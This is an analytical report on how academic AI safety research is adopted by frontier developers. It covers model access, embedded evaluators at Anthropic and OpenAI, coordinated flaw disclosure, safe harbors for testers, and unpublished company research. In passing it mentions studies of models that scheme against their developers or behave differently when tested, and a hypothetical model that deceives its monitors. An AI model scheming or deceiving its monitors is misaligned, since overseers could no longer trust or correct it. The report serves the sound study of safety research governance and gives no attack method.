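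| Judgement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Needed no AI model, or only models behind the frontier | 307 | 64.4% |
| Benefited from stronger models but did not need them | 157 | 32.9% |
| Needed frontier abilities or access | 13 | 2.7% |

The model access a paper needed depended heavily on its subject. All 43 theory papers were in the top row of the table, as were 86.5% of the 104 interpretability papers. Papers on controlling and monitoring models needed frontier models most often, but only 8.9% of them did. Among the most-cited quarter of papers, 7.3% needed frontier models, a higher share than among papers overall.

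The scores are rough. The author checked ten by hand and agreed with the model on five. The other five differed by one level, always between the first two rows of the table. None of the ten involved the bottom row, so the check did not test the category that matters most for the argument. In a separate check on 100 papers, the model put only 5% in that row even when its instructions favoured frontier dependence. The result that few published papers strictly needed the frontier therefore looks fairly secure, but the split between the other two groups does not.

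The definition also makes a low figure likely. A paper that uses a frontier model counts as needing one only if there is evidence that a weaker model would not have been enough. Researchers rarely have a reason to run that comparison, and if they find the same behaviour in a weaker model, the classifier can reasonably put their paper in the middle row.

A more serious problem is that the data include only published research. If a university group wanted to study how a company's newest model behaved during training but could not get access, there would be no paper to count. The data also omit unpublished work inside the companies, which probably depends more on frontier models than published research does. The analysis therefore shows that academics can do a lot of useful research without frontier models, but it cannot show how much research the lack of access prevented.

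It also measured what researchers needed to establish a result, not what a developer needs before using it. Even if a theory tested on a small model is correct, a company may need months to find out whether it applies to a large one. Academics without internal access can at least check their methods on larger models, as Chen and colleagues did. The 2026 analysis gives some support for this. Among papers it could classify by model, 72% of the highly cited ones used both open and closed models, compared with 64% overall. That is only a correlation, and groups with more money can afford to test more models.

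### Joint projects and visiting researchers

A joint project can give academics internal access without making them employees. Chen's team, which included people from Anthropic and Berkeley, could test its training data on an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8. An academic group working alone could have created the same data but not tested it on that model.

Apollo Research worked with OpenAI in a similar way before becoming an embedded evaluator. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes their joint studies of training meant to prevent scheming, where a model secretly works against its developers, and of how models behave when they realise they are being tested. The two organisations then agreed on a much larger project. This fits the British finding that firms which have worked with a university tend to do so again, although Apollo is not a university and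 one example proves little.

Academics can also work at a developer as visitors, though this does not guarantee that the developer will adopt their research. Scott Aaronson was very well placed to argue for his watermark during his leave at OpenAI, but the company remained worried about releasing one.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to its systems and staff. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes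 a commitment to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had started to get employee-like access. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They still had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

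OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table shows how far each arrangement had got by the start of December.

| Evaluator | Developer | Subject | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from its models and practices | Six people at work since October |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological part of its August risk report | Review announced in October, with limited access |
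| Faculty, owned by Accenture | Anthropic | Model testing and simulated attacks | An early-stage partnership |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers | Agreement for six people to spend four months there |
| METR | OpenAI | Bad behaviour in its largest reinforcement-learning run | Agreement for a first assessment, with a second on monitoring planned |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of its own alignment tests | Six weeks of work due to start in early December |
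| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Agreement announced |

Anthropic had therefore kept its promise on access for one evaluator, with some exceptions, but OpenAI had not yet given any of its four evaluators the access that Altman had described. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. The access covers a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected tests and many records of earlier runs. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

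Evaluators' contact with staff is also more limited than "embedded" suggests. Boise State Public Radio reported that if OpenAI employees who are not on an approved list approach Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety group Nightingale, told the station that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and its choice of assessors but concluded that the programme fell short of Altman's pledge, which seems a fair judgement.

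### Whether university researchers qualify

Every evaluator that Anthropic and OpenAI had named by then was a company or a non-profit. Neither developer appears to have excluded universities or explained how a university group could apply.

Anthropic requires that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, which could rule out some of the academics it funds. A professor who once received a few thousand dollars in credits would probably pass, but a laboratory that pays its doctoral students with Anthropic's money might not. A university group might therefore have to choose between developer funding and embedded access, even though both bring it closer to the company.

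In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked who would pay for evaluators' work. University groups have one advantage here, because a professor's salary usually comes from the university. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. METR relies on donations and public money, including some from the UK AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. A public funder could support a university team in the same way.

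The practical conditions suit universities less well. Few professors can leave their teaching for four months. Anthropic also separates METR's embedded team from METR colleagues who work with the company on other projects, as Clubic explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. A professor under the same rule could not discuss the work with most of their research group. New evaluators start with less access and need Anthropic's approval to publish, which would be a bad arrangement for a student who needs papers to graduate.

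Academics may find it easiest to get access by joining an evaluator's team while on leave. A developer could also reserve places for university researchers outside term time. This would bring in people who specialise in the science of testing, which still needs a lot of work. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, warned that results become less reliable as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents. More access would not solve that problem without better methods.

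### What outsiders gain and give up

Internal access makes it easier to study questions the developer needs answered. Within the run that OpenAI selected, METR can set its own priorities and look for failures that the company's existing tests missed. Goodfire's main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, who are supposed to use its findings to make their models safer. Few university papers have readers so ready to act on them. But Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and he has a point. A team that helps a company debug its training is useful but poorly placed to judge whether the run should have started.

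A developer's trust in outside investigators can grow as they work together. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI first gave three outside investigators two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. But access to records is of limited use without enough time to read them, and six days was still very little. The investigators had so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said that the agents' reports often missed key details or were wrong.

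Confidentiality limits what others can learn from this work. Developers can remove some information from evaluators' reports, and OpenAI does not let Transluce publish results on models it uses only internally. Those results will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. They could lead to changes at OpenAI but will not help engineers at other developers.

The companies also choose their assessors. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Some screening is sensible before giving outsiders access to unreleased models, but a company can also use it to exclude its harshest critics. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Unlike a bank, a developer can choose its evaluators and dismiss them.

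Restrictions on ordinary conversation may do the most harm to adoption. An approved list makes it harder to have the informal contact that, according to de Wit-de Vries and colleagues, passes on results better than written reports. Fear of being fired could make such contact harder still. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. CNBC reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to tell outsiders which safeguards do not work.

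### Better research and wider adoption

Some evidence suggests that internal access improves research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which Anthropic said could help other developers. An outsider with only public information would therefore have missed much of what shaped METR's conclusions. Even with access, METR could not settle every question, because much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

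The 2026 analysis of safety papers contains weaker evidence. Frontier developers contributed to 36% of the papers whose authors' employers were known, but to 52% of the highly cited ones. Better access might explain the difference, but so might bigger budgets or well-known names.

There is much less evidence that access increases adoption. OpenAI used CVE-Bench in its decisions, although the test needs only an ordinary programming interface, and Meta adopted direct preference optimisation from a published paper. Aaronson worked inside OpenAI, but the company did not release his watermark. These cases are too few to show that access makes no difference, but they show that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for adoption. Cost, commercial risk and ease of testing seem to have mattered more.

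Access probably helps most when a developer has to adapt a method to its own systems or when the finding concerns something only the company can see. For example, a group that has built a new probe would benefit greatly from a month with the engineers who run the company's monitors, while a group with a clear, cheap test may need only credits and someone at the company willing to run it.

OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow their six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027. Transluce has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI granted or refused. If it also reports which of OpenAI's tests it criticised in the pilot and whether OpenAI has since changed them, outsiders will be able to see whether that access led to adoption.

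## What each side may publish or disclose

Disclosure norms are the rules and customs on what developers and academics may publish, may share privately and must withhold. Disclosure by either side can affect adoption. A university group that finds a flaw in a model has to choose when to tell the developer and when to tell everyone else. A developer that has tried an academic method may keep the result to itself, so the academics never learn whether it worked.

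### How flaw reporting works

The usual procedure comes from software security, where people call it coordinated disclosure:

1. **Discovery.** A researcher finds a flaw and gathers enough evidence for someone else to reproduce it.
2. **Private report.** The researcher tells the company and keeps the details from the public.
3. **Time to repair.** The company gets a fixed period to respond. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, give 90 days as the usual length.
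4. **Publication.** The researcher publishes the finding, ideally after the company has fixed the flaw.

The deadline gives the company a reason to hurry, since customers and attackers will both read the paper. Some evidence from ordinary software suggests that this works. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites 2010 research by Arora, Krishnan and others, which found that disclosure greatly sped up companies' repairs.

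It is harder to tell whether a company has repaired an AI model. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 500 attempts, on average. If the company announces a fix but has changed nothing, a researcher who tries 500 more times still has a 37% chance of seeing no dangerous answers. Companies can also update a model on their own servers without telling anyone, so the researcher may not know which version they are testing.

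A 90-day wait also hurts academics more in AI than in slower fields, because the leading model may change once or twice in that time and another group might publish first.

### A university report that changed products

One Stanford study led several companies to change their services within months. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined prompt caching, which makes models respond faster but could in principle leak information about other customers' prompts. They tested 17 services in September and October 2024. For each test, they compared two sets of 250 measurements and counted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests.

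The researchers found the feature in eight services. In seven of them it worked across different customers, which created the privacy risk. In October they told all eight companies and gave them 60 days, but they waited longer than that and published the paper in February 2025. By then, as far as they knew, at least five companies had made changes, such as separating customers or correcting their documentation.

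This is good evidence that a university report can change products, though it comes from the researchers, not the companies. It is weaker evidence about large AI developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the eight, but the other five were smaller companies whose services ran Meta's open-weight Llama models in the tests. The five companies that made changes could, in theory, have been the smaller ones. Also, a company that corrects its documentation informs customers about a risk without removing it.

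*Whisper Leak* (2025), a later report on a different privacy flaw, names the companies that acted. The researchers told 28 providers about the flaw in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI dealt with it in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to fix it, and several never replied despite repeated reminders. The researchers waited until November to publish, which probably protected some customers, since Microsoft's fix would have missed a 90-day deadline. But Microsoft's security team helped them contact the other companies, and a typical university group would not have that help.

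These companies acted much faster than developers usually do when they adopt a new safety method. A flaw report comes with a publication date and concerns a product the company already sells, and a few engineers may be enough to fix the flaw. A paper that offers a better way to train models has none of these advantages, and a developer can ignore it without consequence.

A developer that pays for a project could adopt the same deadline and promise to tell the researchers within 90 days of the final result whether anyone had tried it and what happened. That would take little staff time, and benchmark authors who now hear nothing back would at least get an answer.

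### Protecting people who test in good faith

In 2024, researchers who tested commercial models often risked breaking the companies' terms of service. The terms banned trying to get around safeguards, which safety researchers may need to do. Longpre, Kapoor and their co-authors knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended. A suspension can also stop a researcher's other projects that use the same model.

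They proposed two kinds of protection, which they called safe harbors:

- **Legal.** The company promises not to sue people who do good-faith research and follow its disclosure rules.
- **Technical.** The company makes reasonable efforts not to suspend those people's accounts, and offers a fair appeal if it does so by mistake.

In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, respect other people's privacy and keep the details confidential for the agreed period. In a post with the same title, the group also announced an open letter asking companies to adopt the protections.

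Under the proposal, protection would depend on what people did, so attackers could not get it just by claiming to be researchers. Someone who stole data or published a dangerous exploit early would lose the protection. For account access, a company could let universities or other trusted bodies vet applicants in advance. The University of Michigan has already acted as this kind of intermediary for research on Meta's social media data.

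At the time, Meta and Anthropic both reserved the right to decide what counted as good faith, so their promises gave little assurance to researchers whose findings embarrassed them. No company can promise protection from criminal law either, and some tests, such as those involving illegal images, could break the law.

Much of the evidence that the rules discouraged research came from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. The authors acknowledged that this left out people who had been too worried to start research, which could have made the problem seem smaller than it was. But people who had trouble with a company were also more likely to join a campaign about it, which could have made the problem seem larger.

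After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, according to a footnote in the paper. It remained somewhat unclear which activities the protection covered. This is one of the clearest cases of academics changing a developer's policy, because the footnote identifies the company, the change and the reason for it, though this is again the academics' own account.

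### Which flaws companies want to hear about

Companies' rules still accommodate security research much better than other safety research. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these, 36% had no public way to report a flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems. Among companies that provide models, only 8% had no reporting channel, and about half mentioned AI-specific problems.

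The table shows how many times the policies accepted or excluded some common types of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a company's model | 9 | 1 |
| Hidden instructions that take over a model | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure answers | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Made-up answers | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but companies clearly prefer to pay for reports of flaws that threaten customers' data or their own property. Some of their reasons for excluding other flaws are sensible. Google says that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI says that some problems cannot be fixed directly. Companies also could not afford to pay for every report of a made-up answer.

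A company may still accept reports of a problem it excludes. Google has a separate channel for reports of abuse, and Anthropic asks for reports about the safety of its models. But a university group that studies harmful answers is less likely to find a clear procedure, a reward or a promised response time than one that studies data leaks.

Legal protection has become fairly common in policies that mention AI flaws, 67% of which include some form of safe harbor, compared with 18% of other policies. This difference should not be credited to the 2024 proposal, because companies that write about AI flaws tend to have more detailed policies in general, and Piao and colleagues did not test why they added the clause.

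### One report for several companies

Many flaws affect more than one model, so a careful researcher may have to report the same flaw several times. Longpre and others argued in 2025 that reporting needed to become simpler and more compatible between organisations. For the FLARE-AI study, Longpre, Zhu and their co-authors then compared 12 existing reporting systems, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, and only three systems let people report anonymously.

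Many of the AI researchers interviewed did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Developers needed to know the exact version of a model and how the researcher had accessed it, for example through a website or another company's product, but most reporting forms asked only for the model's name.

FLARE-AI is their attempt to fix this. It accepts reports of any kind of flaw, requires only six answers and can send one report to several developers, security agencies and databases. They designed it with advice from 49 people, including 14 academics and nine people from AI developers. Several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to it.

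A shared form could save researchers a lot of work, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Sending a report to five companies does not oblige any of them to act on it. FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports, which protects researchers and gives attackers less to steal, but nobody can use the system to check how many reports led to a fix. A public list giving only the date of each report, the company and whether the company had responded would make that possible without describing the flaws.

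### Review before publication

Developers share information less freely than universities do. When a company gives academics confidential material, it usually asks them to sign a nondisclosure agreement. It may also ask to read their papers before publication so that it can remove secrets or apply for a patent. A short review for these purposes is reasonable, but a right to approve the paper is much more worrying because the company could use it to block an unfavorable result.

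Where developers have published the terms of their grant programmes, those terms give them no right to block publication. Restrictions are more likely where academics get access to a company's data or systems. Strauss and colleagues write that academic partnerships typically involve tightly limited access and require the company's approval to publish. They give no count of these agreements, so it is unclear how typical the requirement is. Anthropic's conditions for new embedded evaluators include it.

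Academics may therefore have to choose between studying a released model and publishing freely, or accepting limits on what they publish to get more access. Accepting limits can be worthwhile if the developer fixes the problems they find, but it is a poor choice if the developer neither fixes those problems nor lets the academics describe them. A fair agreement would let the developer remove only specific secrets, within a fixed period, and would let the academics say publicly that it had removed something.

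### Safety research that developers do not publish

Developers publish a lot of safety research but keep some private. The best collection of evidence is *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post by a participant in the MATS research training programme. It relies on a few current and former employees, press reports and public comments, so it can show that unpublished work exists but not how much there is.

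Accounts differ on how much of its safety research OpenAI publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of its safety work went unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that it published most of its research relevant to existential risk. Both could be right, because French-Owen was describing a large effort on practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm, while Gao was writing about a much smaller field. Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled resistance to publishing research that drew attention to existential risk. A former employee who worked on policy said that approval to publish had become harder to get, especially for a paper that described a problem without a solution.

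Google DeepMind appears to have the most formal restrictions. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to convince several staff members before they could publish. Former employees told the newspaper that the company had become reluctant to release papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than theirs. The embargo could easily cover a paper on Gemini's weaknesses, although it was not specifically about safety papers.

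Anthropic seems more open, judging by statements from only two of its researchers. One said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if that hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. The other said more recently that staff were generally free to publish but had to weigh the benefit against the effort.

These accounts mostly date from 2025 or earlier. Since then, developers have had several serious security incidents, and OpenAI has fired three employees over the handling of sensitive information. Both could have made staff more cautious.

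The post's author goes further and suggests that companies might be "safety hoarding", or holding back useful safety research for commercial gain. For instance, a developer might want to be the only one ready for a strict new law, or might hide a good safeguard to avoid paying to use it. Both motives are plausible, but the post gives no example of a developer acting on either. Its author thinks more ordinary reasons, such as a lack of time, probably explain most unpublished work.

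Strauss and colleagues found that 4% of company papers dealt with high-risk subjects such as persuasion, medical advice and misinformation, compared with 6% of university papers. Companies may do little research on these subjects, or they may do a lot and keep it private because it could be used against them in court. Only the companies know which is true, because published papers don't show how much research is kept private.

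### What academics miss

Outsiders can waste time and money when research goes unpublished. Suppose a developer tries a university method, finds that it fails on large models and tells nobody. A university group might then win a grant to develop the same method further. The AI Safety Fund allows up to $600,000 for a project, so each group that pursues the method could spend that much to learn what the developer already knows.

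Academics also struggle to find out what developers need. Each side may neglect an important problem because it assumes the other is already working on it. A call for proposals gives some guidance, but a developer is unlikely to disclose in one that a recent model kept deceiving its monitors and that nobody knew why.

Some duplication is useful. If a university group repeats a secret experiment and publishes the result, every developer can read it, and an independent result is more convincing than a company's own. But it would be better for the group to repeat the work deliberately than by accident.

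Developers have several reasons for withholding research, some much better than others. In most cases, they could still share something useful:

| Reason | What a developer might withhold | What it could share |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A jailbreak that still works | The general weakness, once it has a fix |
| Security | How its monitors recognise an attack | Their error rates and running costs |
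| Competition | A safety method that also makes models more capable | Which published methods failed, and on what size of model |
| Staff time | A small or negative result | A one-page note |
| Contamination | Questions from a private test | The scoring method and a few examples |
| Reputation | A serious problem with no known solution | A private warning to other researchers and regulators |

The case for secrecy is strongest when publication could enable misuse or weaken security. Readers can learn that a safeguard is weak without seeing the full text of a working attack. Keeping tests out of training data is also a good reason for secrecy. Some researchers worry that models will learn to misbehave from training on text about misbehaving models, though it is less clear that keeping papers private would make much difference.

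Competition is a harder reason for withholding research to judge. A better way of supervising a model can also make it more useful, so a developer that publishes the method may help a less careful rival. But companies can use this argument to withhold almost anything. Protecting a company's reputation is the weakest reason, since the public most needs to know about problems that nobody can solve yet.

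Lack of time may be the easiest obstacle to remove. Company researchers rarely get much credit for writing up a failed experiment, and a full paper can take weeks. A short note to the academics who invented the method would often be enough.

### Industry money and secrecy in other fields

Research on other fields gives some reason to worry about industry funding. In a 1997 survey of 2,167 life scientists at American universities, David Blumenthal and colleagues found that about 20% had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. Their reasons included applying for patents, protecting their lead over other scientists and slowing the spread of unwelcome results. Scientists who had research ties with industry or were commercialising their work were more likely to report a delay.

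This does not prove that companies caused the delays, because a scientist with a valuable invention may both attract a company's money and want to keep the details quiet. In a 2015 study of German academics, Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Toole tried to account for differences between those who did and did not get outside funding. They still found that industry sponsorship was associated with more delay and secrecy.

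The patent part of this evidence probably does not apply to AI safety, where researchers seem to patent very little. Computer scientists also tend to post papers online before peer review, so they can publish within days. The worry about unwelcome results applies more directly, because a developer often funds safety research on the models it sells, whereas a drug company may fund basic biology unrelated to its products.

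Delays would also do more damage in AI than in drug research, because a warning six months late could arrive after the company has stopped selling the model it concerns.

Self-driving cars are a closer comparison, because safety is a selling point and the technology changes quickly. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes a 2025 interview study by Sandhaus and colleagues, who asked why companies shared so little crash data. Some interviewees saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage rather than something that belonged to the public. AI developers may feel less competitive pressure to withhold such knowledge, because customers cannot easily tell how safe a chatbot is. That pressure could grow if customers start to compare developers on safety.

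### Sharing between developers

Developers can also share information with one another without publishing it. In March 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new abilities in their models. The full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how binding it is. Based on the public description, it does not appear to cover solutions such as better training methods or safeguards.

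This could help a university's finding spread. If an academic reports a flaw to OpenAI, the company could warn the other three, and all four might fix it before the paper comes out. But the academic might hear back only from OpenAI, or from nobody. Measuring adoption by counting replies to the academic would then show one company or none, even though all four had fixed the flaw.

It is unclear how often developers pass flaw reports to competitors. Longpre, Zhu and their co-authors found little evidence that they do, but companies have little reason to announce it. Staff also exchange ideas informally. According to the post on closed-door research, a former OpenAI employee said that breakthroughs tend to spread by word of mouth, which helps companies in the same city.

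Private sharing also makes it harder to trace an idea to its source. If one developer reads a paper and tells the others, a single contact between a university and a company can have a much larger effect than it seems to.

The Forum is well placed to keep academics informed because it also manages the AI Safety Fund. It could ask its members once a year which of the fund's projects they had used, and publish how many had used each one without naming them. Researchers would learn whether companies had used their work, and no member would have to reveal its methods. The Forum has not announced any plan to do this.

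### What the law makes public

Developers used to decide what to publish about their safety practices, but the law now requires some disclosure. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that 12 companies had published policies on severe risks by December 2025, before California's law on such risks, SB 53, took effect. All 12 policies described safeguards for released models, and nine specified the model abilities that would trigger stronger protection.

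The table gives the main publication duties as of December 2026.

| Law | What developers must publish | What it could show about adoption |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model that includes a summary of the largest developers' risk assessments | Which tests a developer says it uses, and whether outside evaluators took part |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | A summary of the content used for training | Possibly some information about how a developer chooses its data |
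| New York's RAISE Act | Nothing yet, as it takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Nothing yet |

SB 53 is the most useful of these for tracing adoption, because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a developer's framework commits it to running a particular university test before every release, it would have to change the framework to drop the test, and outsiders could compare the two versions. But a developer can avoid this by promising only to run "appropriate" tests. It may also remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes.

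EU regulators get more information than the public. Developers have to prepare technical documents for regulators and give some information to the businesses that build on their models. METR notes that developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice must also define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. However, they have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. A regulator might therefore be able to tell that a developer had adopted a university's method even if the university could not.

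None of these laws requires a developer to name the research behind a safeguard, so a company can describe a monitor in detail and comply fully without revealing where the idea came from. Lawmakers did not write the rules to trace the origins of safeguards, and it would be unreasonable to expect a complete history of every method.

A developer could help a great deal by publishing, with each new model, a short list of the outside tests and published methods it had used, the version of each, and any it had dropped since the previous model. Most of this information would already be in its internal records. The developer could leave out anything that would help an attacker, and it would not have to explain why it had dropped a method. Academics would still have to ask for the reasons, but the list would show them which developers to ask.
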